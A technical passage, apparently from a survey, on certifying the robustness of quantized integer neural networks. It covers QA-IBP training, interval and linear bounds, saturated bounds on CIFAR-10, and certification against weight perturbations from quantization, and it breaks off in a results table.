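One could make the test less conservative by including the tie-breaking rule. The predicted class would then have to beat every class with a smaller index but only match those with a larger one, which would certify the example at ±4. But the certificate would depend on the device breaking ties in the same way, while the strict test is valid under any rule. The strict test therefore seems the better choice if the certificate has to remain valid in other software.

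Ties matter more in an integer network than in a floating-point one because rounding produces so many of them. For example, every sum from 2,560 to 2,623 gives a score of 40. The sharper form of IBP, which bounds the differences between logits directly, can prove that one sum is always larger than another, but sums of 2,623 and 2,560 still tie if the device rounds them before comparing. This bound therefore directly proves which class wins only if the device compares the unrounded sums.

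Lechner and colleagues call a network robust at radius ε if the prediction is the same for every input *less than* ε away, but their intervals run from x − ε to x + ε and include both ends. For integers, "less than 4" means "at most 3", so the ±3 row proves that the example is robust at radius 4 by their definition, even though QA-IBP at radius 4 can't certify it.

This error is harmless for certificates, since QA-IBP proves slightly more than the definition requires, but it matters for attacks. With the classes in the opposite order, a search of the box would find (96, 64), which is exactly 4 away and so doesn't count as an attack under the definition. It is simplest to read a QA-IBP certificate at radius 4 as covering changes up to and including 4, which agrees with the usual definition of the box.

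### Why linear relaxations fit step functions less well

IBP is crude, and verifiers for floating-point networks often use linear relaxations instead. These enclose each activation function between straight lines, as zonotopes do. Lechner and colleagues say they are less suited to quantized networks, whose activations are piecewise constant.

A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a single line describes it exactly when a neuron's interval lies entirely on one side of zero. Only the remaining neurons need a band of nonzero width. Rounding is a step function, and no single line matches it over more than one step. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) adds rounding to the verifier Marabou by bounding the rounded value to within half a step of the original. Debbas and colleagues prove that this is the narrowest possible band when the interval crosses at least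 one rounding threshold and stays within the representable range. Nearly every neuron therefore contributes some error, including those that a floating-point analysis would treat exactly.

In the worked example, a linear relaxation gives a looser bound than intervals do. With changes of ±3, the difference between the two sums lies between 160 and 1,120, or 2.5 and 17.5 after scaling. Taking the floor of both scores can reduce the difference by almost 1, so the relaxation guarantees a margin of just over 1.5. The intervals give 41 − 38 = 3, which is the true minimum because the same corner (97, 63) is the worst case for both classes.

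Linear relaxation gives much tighter bounds than intervals when a layer subtracts one of two identical neurons from the other. The true difference is always zero. If both scores lie between 41 and 48, intervals bound the difference between −7 and 7, while linear relaxation bounds it between −1 and 1. Linear relaxation doesn't reach exactly zero because it treats the two rounding errors as independent.

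Saturation can loosen the bounds much more than rounding does. If a neuron's scaled sum can lie anywhere between −50 and 400, and its output is capped at 255, the formulas of Debbas and colleagues give a best straight band around the combined rounding and saturation that extends about 46 steps to either side of its centre line, compared with about 22 for a plain ReLU on the same interval. Their constrained zonotopes recover some of the lost precision. The full set of constraints gives the tightest convex enclosure of a single neuron's rounding and saturation, but in their tests it narrowed the output intervals by less than 0.6% compared with a lighter version that was 35–46% faster.

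More computation can make the bounds tighter still. In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) model a neuron's staircase together with its weighted sum in a mixed-integer program. The tightest such model can need exponentially many inequalities, so they add one only when a candidate solution violates it. Finding a violated inequality takes little more than linear time. They also let the function take both values at each jump, reasoning that jumps occupy a set of measure zero. In integer arithmetic, however, sums do land exactly on jumps, as 2,560 does in the example, so the model may allow a score of 39 that the network never produces. The verifier remains sound but loses a little precision.

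Lechner and colleagues' remark is therefore right about the penalty at each neuron, but it doesn't show that intervals always give tighter bounds. Intervals are certainly simpler, since QA-IBP evaluates the staircase twice per neuron and needs no solver.

### Do robust integer networks exist?

Bounds are of little use if no robust network exists to be found. Lechner and colleagues prove that one does exist for one-dimensional data. Let D be a finite set of labelled k-bit numbers, any two of which are at least 2ε apart. Then some integer network with ReLU activations is ε-robust at every point of D, and it needs on the order of

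|D| · ⌈ε · 2^k + 1⌉

neurons, where |D| is the number of data points and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The proof builds a network that acts as a lookup table. If neighbouring inputs are 2^−k apart, at most ⌈2ε · 2^k + 1⌉ of them lie within ε of a given data point. With 8-bit inputs and a radius of four steps, this limit is 9, although only 7 inputs are strictly closer than four steps. The proof lists all N such inputs with their required labels. It assigns each input a group of five hidden neurons, which should output the label at that input and zero everywhere else. Adding the groups' outputs gives a network with 5N hidden neurons that produces the required label at every listed input.

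The published formula for these groups contains a mistake. Write d for the difference between the network's input and the listed one. The formula multiplies the label by

ReLU(d + 1) − ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) − ReLU(−d − 1) − 1.

Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, this simplifies to (d + 1) − d − 1, which is zero for every input. The repair is easy:

ReLU(d + 1) − 2 ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 1)

equals 1 at d = 0 and 0 at every other integer. It takes three neurons instead of five, so the theorem and its neuron count stand.

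A lookup table is impractical for image classifiers. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image can go up or down by one grey level or stay the same, the box contains 3^784 images. The theorem also concerns whether a network is robust, not whether QA-IBP can prove it. Over an input and its two neighbours, the repaired formula only takes the values 0 and 1, but the interval rules give bounds of −2 and 2. The interval rules are exact for a single input, so a verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the box.

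Lechner and colleagues add that the result does not hold for real-valued networks with continuous activation functions. They cite *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) and an example in which the points −2 and 2 have label −1 and the point 0 has label 1. The network's prediction is the sign of its output. They say no continuous network can classify these points robustly at radius 1.

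But the small ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, does that. It is positive for every x strictly between −1 and 1, and negative between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. It equals zero at −1 and 1, but Lechner and colleagues' definition excludes those points because they are exactly 1 away from the data. If the neighbourhoods did include their endpoints, −1 would belong to those of both −2 and 0 and would need two different labels. No function could then succeed, on integers or on real numbers, so the claimed contrast fails under either reading.

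Mirman and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network and these three points, there is some radius below 1 at which IBP fails to prove robustness. In the function above, for inputs between −a and a, IBP allows ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to both equal a at once, so it returns a lower bound of 1 − 2a, while the true minimum is 1 − a. It therefore proves robustness around 0 only for radii below 1/2. Mirman and colleagues also proved that a robust ReLU network with one hidden layer exists for any such one-dimensional dataset, which contradicts the claim that cites them.

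Their impossibility result rules out only the existence of a single network that IBP can certify at every radius below 1. For any given radius below 1, a suitable network exists. This follows from an earlier theorem, which Hwang and colleagues describe, that networks can approximate any continuous function with interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range.

For any target function rounded to floating-point numbers, Hwang and colleagues construct a floating-point network whose interval bounds equal the rounded function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. Any robust classifier therefore has a floating-point counterpart that makes the same predictions on the data and that interval analysis can prove robust. Over the real numbers, exact interval bounds are impossible even for some simple piecewise linear functions. The results differ because a floating-point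 network has to match only finitely many inputs and boxes.

Park and colleagues generalise the existence result for integer networks. They show that fixed-point networks with at least 4 bits and common activation functions, including the ReLU, can represent every function from fixed-point vectors to fixed-point numbers, in any dimension, even if the weights are only −1 and 1. A robust integer classifier therefore exists for images as well, provided the labels don't conflict. However, Park and colleagues assume rounding to the nearest value and biases of unlimited size, neither of which matches the QA-IBP layer. Their theorem also covers only the network's outputs, so interval bounds on such a network may not be tight enough to prove it robust.

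## Training an integer network on its own bounds

The existence proofs are little help in finding a robust integer network for real images. QA-IBP searches for one by gradient descent, using the interval bounds of the integer arithmetic as the training objective. The main obstacle is that gradient descent makes tiny adjustments, but the integers in a quantized network can only change by whole steps.

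### The training procedure

Lechner and colleagues begin with 5,000 training steps without intervals, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so that QA-IBP starts from a network that has already learned something about the images. After that, each step takes a batch of 512 images and does the following:

1. Round the stored floating-point weights and biases to their fixed-point formats.
2. Put a box around each image, using the current radius ε.
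3. Propagate the lower and upper bounds through every layer, rounding and saturating them as the integer network would.
4. Compute the loss from the bounds on the output scores.
5. Send the gradient back through the layers and update the stored floating-point weights.

In step 5 the straight-through estimator lets the gradient through the rounding but not through saturated bounds, which causes serious trouble on CIFAR-10.

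The stored weights have to be floating-point numbers because each update is so small. At the main learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.0001 per step, while neighbouring Q2.6 values are 0.0156 apart. A weight therefore needs about 150 updates in the same direction to change by one integer. If the program stored only the integers, rounding would erase nearly every update.

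The loss compares the lower bound l_y of the correct class with the upper bound u_i of each other class:

loss = Σ max(0, u_i − l_y), summed over the wrong classes i.

This is a hinge loss, so a wrong class adds nothing once its upper bound is below the correct class's lower bound. In the earlier example, the last layer has inputs 100 and 60, weights (48, −32) for class 1 and (−16, 64) for class 2, and a scale of 1/64. If each input can change by up to 5, the score for class 1 lies between 38 and 51 and the score for class 2 between 28 and 41. Class 1 is correct, so the loss is 41 − 38 = 3. Changing the weight −32 to −31 raises the lower bound for class 1 to 39 and reduces the loss to 2.

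During training, Lechner and colleagues also use the sharper form of IBP that bounds the difference between two scores directly. In the example this gives 2.5 instead of 3, partly because it skips the rounding in the last layer. Skipping that rounding can't produce a false certificate as long as the verifier that checks the finished network includes it.

When u_i equals l_y, the loss is zero but the strict test for robustness fails. Lechner and colleagues write the loss as u_i − l_y multiplied by 1 when u_i ≥ l_y and by 0 otherwise, so the gradient still pushes tied bounds apart. Implementing the same loss with a library's ReLU function usually gives a gradient of zero at a tie.

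A more basic weakness of the hinge is that it requires no margin. Apart from rounding, halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves the loss without changing any prediction or certificate. A network that gives every class a score of zero for every image also has a loss of zero, although it certifies nothing. With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss used in floating-point IBP would be ln 10, or about 2.3, for such a network. Requiring l_y to exceed u_i by some fixed amount would remove this problem, but the published loss has no such requirement.

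### Settings and architectures

Lechner and colleagues use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with the learning rate and weight decay both set to 10⁻⁴. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of the gradient. They raise ε linearly from 0 to 4 during QA-IBP training. It is unclear from their description whether training then continues at the full radius.

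The MNIST network has five convolutional layers with 64, 128, 256, 384 and 512 filters, followed by a layer of 128 neurons and an output layer of 10. The networks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller, with three convolutional layers of 64, 96 and 128 filters and the same last two layers. All the networks use 5 × 5 filters in the first layer, 3 × 3 filters in the later convolutional layers, and a capped ReLU for the hidden neurons. Every layer is 8-bit, including the first and last, which some quantization methods leave at higher precision because quantizing them reduces accuracy.

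Lechner and colleagues report training for 5,000,000 gradient steps on a single GPU, which is the strangest of their settings. At 512 images per step, that is 2.56 billion images, or about 42,700 passes over the 60,000 MNIST training images. The 5,000 preliminary steps come to only 43 passes. A run this long is possible, since a rough count of the multiplications in the MNIST network suggests it would take two to twelve days on a GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, depending on how the convolutions treat the image border. But it would be extraordinarily long for MNIST, and the number could be a misprint, so it is worth checking against the released code before repeating the experiment.

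### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The table gives the percentages that Lechner and colleagues published. They took the first two rows from Henzinger and colleagues for comparison.

| Method | MNIST, standard | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, standard | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with Giacobbe's encoding | 97.1 | 92 | 0 | 85.6 | 44 | 0 |
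| Solver with Henzinger's encoding | 97.1 | 99 | 53 | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| QA-IBP | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

On MNIST, QA-IBP certifies nearly every image that the network classifies correctly, even at radius 4. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between standard and certified accuracy at radius 4 is 26.5 percentage points. Some of the correctly classified images that weren't certified may still be robust, since the verifier ran for at most 20 seconds on each.

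A radius of 1 almost certainly means one grey level out of 255. Giacobbe and colleagues kept the input layer at the 8-bit precision of the original images, whatever the width of the other layers, so a change of 1 in their experiments is one grey level. Neither later paper states the unit, but Henzinger and colleagues used Giacobbe's method as their baseline, and Lechner and colleagues chose radii of 1 and 4 to match Henzinger's experiments. The only reason for doubt is that Henzinger and colleagues used a 6-bit network. If they also rounded the images to 6 bits, a radius of 1 would be about four grey levels.

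A radius of 4 grey levels is 4/255, or about 0.016, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Floating-point work on MNIST normally uses much larger radii. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), the conference version of Gowal and colleagues' IBP paper, reports a certified accuracy of 91.95% at a radius of 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels, or 19 times the largest radius in the QA-IBP experiments. The 95.6% for QA-IBP is a good result, but it was achieved on an easy version of the task.

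### Why the comparison is weak

The first two rows of the table describe the same network, tested with two verification methods. Henzinger and colleagues trained this small 6-bit architecture, which has 52,650 parameters and no convolutional layers, on each dataset. They used quantization-aware training but mention no training for robustness. The QA-IBP network for MNIST is much larger, with about three million weights in its convolutional layers alone.

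Henzinger and colleagues' figures count the images for which the solver finished in time. They are not really certified accuracies either, because a solver can finish by finding an attack as well as by proving robustness. Of 97 MNIST images at radius 4, the older encoding finished on 1 and the new one on 54. Both were tested on the same network, so the difference measures only the solver. The 36% for Fashion-MNIST at radius 4 apparently comes from 18 finished images out of 50. By contrast, Lechner and colleagues ran their verifier on the whole test set. They do flag the oddest figure, the 99% on MNIST at radius 1, which is higher than the network's standard accuracy because it comes from a small subset.

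Certified training does better than this, as expected. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the intervals narrow or move the decision boundary away from the images, so the solver's search is hard even where the network is robust. At radius 1 on MNIST, though, ordinary training may be nearly enough for robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues also used ordinary training on a small convolutional network, then converted it to 6 bits. They proved it robust on 99% of the images they tested, apparently at radii of one or two grey levels, with a median time of 3 hours and 39 minutes per image. At radius 1, the benefit of QA-IBP is mostly that proofs take little computation. The results at radius 4 are better evidence that it makes networks more robust.

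Lechner and colleagues do not report two other baselines that would have been more informative. One is the same convolutional network with ordinary quantization-aware training, checked by the same verifier. The other is the same network trained with floating-point IBP, converted to 8 bits and checked again as an integer network. The second would show whether training needs to imitate the integer arithmetic or whether it is enough to do so when verifying.

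### The failure on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues tried three values for the weight decay. The table gives standard accuracy and certified accuracy at the two radii.

| Weight decay | Standard | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

None of these networks is very useful. The first is certifiably robust on three quarters of the images it classifies correctly, but it misclassifies 70% of unaltered images. The last is a decent classifier for its size, but none of its classifications could be certified, even against changes of one grey level. Larger networks behaved like the last one on all three datasets.

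The well-known trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which Lechner and colleagues use to explain the results, does not fully account for them. At twice the radius, Gowal and colleagues' floating-point IBP certified more images than the first network in the table classifies correctly on unperturbed images. The SABR network that Xu and Singh trained also combined a standard accuracy near 80% with certificates for most images at 2/255 before conversion. Those networks were larger or had stronger verifiers, but they show that a fall from 83.1% to zero at one grey level is not inevitable on CIFAR-10.

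Lechner and colleagues' own diagnosis is more convincing. They found that the bounds of hidden neurons saturate at the ends of the representable range, while the actual activations do not. The gradient through a saturated bound is zero, so training can no longer narrow it.

A single neuron in the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network shows how this happens. It has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs. Suppose its weights have mixed signs and an absolute value of 4, which is 0.0625 in Q2.6 and about the usual size at the start of training. Suppose also that its activation for some image is 100 and the cap is 255. If every input can vary by one step in either direction, the weighted sum can vary by up to 576 × 4 = 2,304 in either direction, which is 36 steps after dividing by 64.

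| Change allowed in each input | Bounds before saturation | Bounds after saturation | Gradient through lower bound | Gradient through upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 28 to 172 | 28 to 172 | yes | yes |
| ±4 | −44 to 244 | 0 to 244 | no | yes |
| ±5 | −80 to 280 | 0 to 255 | no | no |

At ±5 the bounds cover the neuron's entire output range, although its activation for the image is still 100. A small change to any of the 576 weights changes neither bound, so the neuron contributes nothing to the gradient of those weights. If the cap were 127, as it would be with signed activations, the upper bound would already saturate at ±1.

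The problem is specific to quantized networks because a floating-point ReLU has no cap. Its lower bound would also stop at zero, but its upper bound would be 280, and the gradient would keep pushing it down. The cap is useful for verification because, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, it limits how loose a neuron's bounds can become. In training, however, it removes the gradient that would tighten them.

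The damage is worst when a whole layer saturates. Every later layer then receives the same intervals for every image, so the output bounds no longer depend on the image. The layers before the saturated one receive no gradient. Standard accuracy can stay high because the weights still encode what the network learned in pre-training and while ε was small. This fits the last row of the CIFAR-10 table.

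Weight decay acts on weights even where the gradient has vanished. If it halves the weights in the example, the bounds at ±5 extend 90 steps from the centre instead of 180, and the upper bound comes back into range. But it also shrinks useful weights, which would explain why strong decay gives certificates but poor accuracy.

However, the published settings don't fit this account perfectly. Some libraries multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, and others don't. If the training code did, a decay of 10⁻⁴ would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only 5% over 5,000,000 steps, too little to matter. If it didn't, even the weakest decay in the table would halve such a weight about 70 times, and no bound could stay saturated for long. A much shorter run without the multiplication would fit the results better, which is another reason to check the step count.

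Lechner and colleagues also don't report how many neurons saturated or how large the gradients were, so readers can't tell how early in training the bounds saturate or in which layers. The number of inputs per neuron can't be the only cause, because each neuron in the last convolutional layer of the MNIST network has 3,456 inputs, six times as many as in the example, and that network trained well.

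### Detecting saturated bounds

Detecting the problem requires logging the bounds in every layer, before saturation, as ε rises, because neither standard accuracy nor the usual check for saturated activations will reveal it. The sign to look for is that a large share of neurons have a lower bound at or below zero and an upper bound above the cap, while few actual activations reach the cap. A lower bound of zero alone is normal in a ReLU network.

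Logging the size of the gradient in each layer also helps. If the bounds are saturating, the gradient in the early layers falls towards zero while the loss stays well above zero, whereas in successful training both fall towards zero. Comparing the output bounds of a few very different images is even quicker. If the bounds are identical, at least one whole layer has saturated.

To confirm the cause, one can repeat a short run with the cap set too high to take effect and everything else unchanged, including the rounding. If certified accuracy recovers, the cap was the problem. Otherwise, the loss, the ε schedule or the rounding is a more likely cause.

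### Possible remedies

Lechner and colleagues suggest adapting the range of each layer to its bounds. Existing methods that adjust the range during training would not do this, because they follow the actual activations, which never left the range. In the example at ±5, switching from Q4.4 to Q5.3 halves all the numbers, so the bounds become −40 to 140 and the upper one has a gradient again. This reduces precision, since the activation of 100 steps becomes 50 steps that are each twice as large. The range could narrow again once training has tightened the bounds, but it has to be fixed before the final verification.

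Learning the range by gradient descent can have drawbacks. PACT, a method for ordinary quantization-aware training, learns the cap as an extra parameter. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of the robustness of quantized models, notes that PACT provides no gradient below the cap, which can itself make gradients vanish. The same paper describes LSQ, which learns the step size instead, as avoiding this limitation.

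A loss on bounds would also tend to lower the cap until it cut off real activations. Widening a neuron's interval can never tighten the bounds in later layers, so when only the upper bound is saturated at the cap, gradient descent can reduce the loss by lowering the cap but not by raising it. Learning the step size has the same effect, because the cap is a fixed number of steps. A practitioner would probably have to add an ordinary loss on the unaltered images to stop this, and the weights behind a saturated bound would still get no gradient.

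Mixed precision avoids the loss of resolution. With the same step size, 10-bit activations have four times the range of 8-bit ones, and only the layers that saturate would need them. The hardware must support them, though, and chips like the MAX7800x accept only 8-bit activations.

SABR's smaller boxes make saturation less likely. Training on a box 40% as wide would reduce ±5 in the example to ±2, where neither bound saturates. Verification must still cover the full radius, where the bounds may saturate again, so this approach needs a verifier that can split the box into smaller parts. An easier experiment would be to extend the straight-through estimator to saturation, so that an upper bound of 280 still receives a gradient that pushes it down. That gradient would be wrong for small changes, which have no effect until the bound is back in range, but the gradient for rounding is wrong in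 the same sense and works.

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these changes on QA-IBP since Lechner and colleagues presented it at AAAI 2023. The closest later work uses other methods. *ARQ* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose a bit width for each layer while preserving certified robustness, but its certificates are statistical, so it has no interval bounds that could saturate. Xu and Singh train the network to tolerate changes to its own weights; they know of QA-IBP but do not try to repair it.

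## Training for a range of quantizations instead of one

QA-IBP requires the integer format before training starts, because its bounds depend on the step size, range and rounding rule of every layer. Developers have this information when they train a network for one particular chip, but often not when they publish a network for others to install.

Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, report that chip vendors' compilers differ in how they scale and clip values, and that many are black boxes. They tested one ordinarily trained network on two chips, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Its accuracy was 62.3% in floating point, 64.3% on the first chip and 62.7% on the second. These differences are small, but a certificate for one chip's arithmetic does not cover the other's.

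The format can also change while a device is in use. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) gives the example of a device that switches to a 4-bit network when its battery falls below 20%. Ordinary quantization-aware training handles such changes poorly. Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues point out in *Robust Quantization* (2020) that simulating one quantizer during training makes the network depend on that bit width and exact way of rounding.

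Dhahri and Urban's remedy is to clip the largest weights repeatedly during training, which allows a finer quantization step, and to phase in simulated rounding. This raised accuracy on the two chips to 64.6% and 65.1%, but it gives no proof of how the network behaves on any input. A proof that holds for an unknown format must cover every quantization up to some size.

### Certified bounds on changes to the weights

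Rounding a weight changes it by a small, bounded amount, so one can ask how far the weights can move before the network's answer changes. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) computed bounds on this distance in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. Their motivations were quantization and attacks that tamper with the weights stored in a device's memory.

The method takes an unaltered image and lets every weight in a layer change by up to e. It computes a lower bound on the correct logit and an upper bound on each of the others. The bounds widen as e grows, so a binary search finds the largest e at which the correct class provably has the highest logit. This value of e is the certified radius for the weights, and it depends on the image.

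The certified radii were tiny except near the output. For a ten-layer MNIST network, the radius was 0.0083 in the last layer, 0.0003 in the ninth, 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the eighth and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the seventh. Rounding to the Q2.6 format moves a weight by up to 0.0078, which is within the certified radius only for the last layer. Keeping the error in the seventh layer below 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 19 bits if its weights lie between −1 and 1.

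Much of this probably reflects loose bounds, which Weng and colleagues blame for the decline towards earlier layers. An attack on the same network's weights changed them by 0.042 to 0.073, thousands of times the certified radius in the seventh layer. But the attack didn't try to minimise the largest change to any single weight, so the true limit could be anywhere in between.

Weng and colleagues also used the radii to guide quantization, by requiring each quantized weight to stay within a threshold of its original value. This improved the test accuracy of an eight-layer network for reading house numbers by around 10%. The gain comes without a guarantee, because the threshold was usually the median radius over 100 training images and so exceeded the certified radius for about half of them.

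### The interval rule for uncertain weights

If only one layer's weights can change, its inputs are known exactly and its sums are linear in the unknown weights. When several layers change at once, a later layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs. Weng and colleagues handle this case with intervals, using a short extension of ordinary IBP.

Let the layer's input have centre x and radius r, and let W be the weight matrix before rounding. The device uses W + D instead, where no entry of D exceeds e in absolute value. The actual input is x + d, where each entry of d is at most the matching entry of r. Multiplying out gives

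(W + D)(x + d) = Wx + Wd + D(x + d).

The first term, plus the bias, is the new centre. The second is at most |W| r, as in ordinary IBP. In the third, each entry of D is at most e and each entry of x + d is at most |xⱼ| + rⱼ, so the term can't exceed e times the sum of these numbers. The new centre and radius are therefore

μ′ = Wx + b and r′ = |W| r + e(‖x‖₁ + ‖r‖₁),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x and ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the radii. If the bias is also uncertain, its maximum error is added to r′.

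In the neuron 2a − 3c + 1 from earlier, a has centre 0.5, c has centre 0.4 and both have radius 0.1. With exact weights, the neuron's value lies between 0.3 and 1.3. If each weight can be off by 0.05, the radius grows by 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.055, and the interval becomes 0.245 to 1.355. The true range is 0.255 to 1.345. The rule is slightly loose because it allows c to be 0.3 in one term and 0.5 in another.

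The extra term doesn't depend on the size of the weights, but it grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large in wide layers. If a neuron has 576 inputs that average 0.5, and each weight can be off by half a Q2.6 step, or 1/128, then the term e‖x‖₁ is 288/128 = 2.25, which is 36 steps of the Q4.4 activation format. This widens the bounds on an unaltered image as much as letting every input change by one step did for the neuron of the same width in the previous section's saturation example.

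Real rounding errors mostly cancel. If the 576 errors were independent and every input were 0.5, they would typically shift the neuron by less than one step. The bound is so much larger because it has to cover the case where every error shifts the neuron in the same direction. QA-IBP rounds the weights first and then treats them as known, so e is zero and these errors add nothing to its bound.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, instead bound the change in the margin with a single formula. For the last layer, the bound is 2e‖z‖₁, where z is the layer's input. The interval rule gives the same bound for two logits when r is zero. For an earlier layer, the formula multiplies by the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer in between, so the bound also grows quickly with depth. They add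 a penalty based on the formula to the training loss, arguing that training on Weng's bounds would need an extra optimization routine and more computation.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced software that makes such bounds easier to compute for other architectures. The software treats weights as uncertain inputs and propagates linear bounds through any network. Xu, Shi and colleagues used it to train a network whose loss provably stays low for all nearby weights, but they were studying how networks generalise, not integer hardware.

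### Covering every quantization up to a given size

In *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025) consider quantization of weights, inputs and activations. They fix a maximum quantization diameter and ask how far the output of any quantized network within that limit can be from the original network's output on a finite dataset.

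They formulate this as a bilinear optimization problem, because each layer multiplies weights by activations and both are unknown. The product is linear in the weights when the activations are fixed, and linear in the activations when the weights are fixed, but not linear in both together. Such problems are hard to solve exactly because they are not convex, but a solver can still return provable bounds on the worst case.

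Solving an optimization problem for each image would be too slow during training, so Dang and colleagues use a quick scheme based on interval bound propagation. Under the interval rule above, rounding an activation to the nearest grid point adds half a step to the radius of its interval, and rounding down extends the interval downwards by up to a full step. If the saturation limit is also unknown, the lower bound has to use the limit's smallest possible value and the upper bound its largest.

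One training run then covers a continuous family of formats, because any quantization with smaller errors falls inside the intervals. Dang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They obtained non-trivial bounds on guaranteed accuracy for several architectures and found that training on the intervals significantly improved robustness to quantization.

However, this approach requires the network to tolerate many quantizations that no device will ever use. A whole neighbourhood of weights has to work, whereas QA-IBP only has to find weights that work after one particular rounding, which is easier if the format is known. Training for the neighbourhood allows the format to be chosen later, provided that the finished integer network passes its own check.

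### Robustness to quantization and robustness to altered inputs

A guarantee against quantization covers changes to the network for a fixed image. It is easily confused with a guarantee against adversarial examples, which covers changes to the image for a fixed network. Two classifiers with a single input x show that neither guarantee implies the other. Each has exact biases and a score margin that must stay positive.

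The first example has margin 10x + 0.5 and input 0. An error in the weight changes nothing because the weight is multiplied by zero, but lowering the input by 0.1 reduces the margin from 0.5 to −0.5. The second example has margin 0.01x − 0.5 and input 100, so its margin is also 0.5. Changing this input by 0.1 changes the margin by only 0.001, but a weight error of 1/128 can lower the margin by 0.78 and change the answer.

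The interval rule can prove either property or both. With r = 0 at the input and e > 0, it covers every allowed network on the unaltered image. With r = ε and e = 0, it is ordinary IBP. With both positive, it covers every allowed image on every allowed network, as a certificate for an unknown chip requires.

Weng and colleagues state that their bounds concern unaltered images. Dang and colleagues come closer to covering attacked images as well, because rounding an input, like attacking it, moves it within a small box. Their bounds would cover an attack if they let every input value move independently by at least the attack's radius.

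Training a network to tolerate changes to its weights can even make it less robust to altered inputs. In experiments with adversarial training, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations somewhat improved robustness to altered inputs, but larger ones reduced it. The paper attributes the reduction to the network having to use up capacity defending against changes to its weights.

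Consistency can also be guaranteed when the network is used. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) bounds the highest confidence that any inconsistently classified input can have, and uses this bound to detect and correct inconsistencies on the device. The corrected system always returns the floating-point network's class, even when that class is wrong. This does not by itself protect against altered images, but a certificate for the floating-point network would also hold for the corrected system.

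### How CACTUS trains for both

Xu and Singh's CACTUS aims for both kinds of robustness at once. Its loss combines the standard loss and SABR's certified loss over several versions of the same network, so training optimizes the compressed versions as well as the original.

Xu and Singh first apply this idea to pruning, which compresses a network by setting some of its weights to zero. For each batch of images, they train on the full network and on one pruned copy, with a randomly chosen share of the weights removed. Adding more copies helped little and took longer.

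For quantization they don't train on rounded copies, because rounding has no useful gradient. They look instead for the worst small change to the weights. Writing θ for the weights, Δ for the change and η for its maximum size, they define

Δ* = the Δ with every |Δᵢ| ≤ η that maximises L_std(θ + Δ) + L_cert(θ + Δ),

where L_std is the standard loss and L_cert the certified one. Training then adjusts θ to lower the loss at θ + Δ*. The weights are real numbers throughout, so ordinary gradients suffice and the straight-through estimator isn't needed. *Robust Training of Neural Networks at Arbitrary Precision and Sparsity* likewise models quantization as added noise, on the grounds that the straight-through estimator ignores quantization in the backward pass. It offers no certificates.

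### The theorem and its limits

Xu and Singh justify the substitution with a theorem. If a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a step q ≤ 2η, the combined loss at θ + Δ* is at least as large as that of the quantized network.

Rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves each weight by at most q/2, which is at most η. The rounding error is therefore one of the changes Δ included in the maximisation. The maximum is at least as large as the value at any one Δ, so the inequality follows.

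The appendix gives this version. The main text requires q ≤ η, which is twice as strict. Rounding to nearest doesn't need the stricter condition, but rounding down would, so an auditor should apply it unless the compiler's rounding rule is known.

The theorem is correct, but it is much weaker than a certificate. It assumes that Δ* is the exact worst change, but training only approximates Δ* with gradient steps. The loss at this approximation is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the quantized network's loss could be higher. Adversarial training on images has the same weakness.

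Finding the exact worst change wouldn't prove robustness either, because the SABR loss is not a sound bound. Neither of the two quantities compared in the theorem proves that a network is robust, so each compressed network still needs its own verification after training.

The theorem is also limited to rounding of the weights. An 8-bit network rounds and saturates its activations too, and no single change to the weights reproduces that for all inputs. Weights that saturate can also fall outside the theorem, since clamping may move them by more than half a step.

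### Why the weight changes are so large

Xu and Singh tested four values of η on CIFAR-10 at an input radius of 8/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| η | Before conversion | fp16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.47 / 36.27 | 45.17 / 28.45 | 42.36 / 16.72 |
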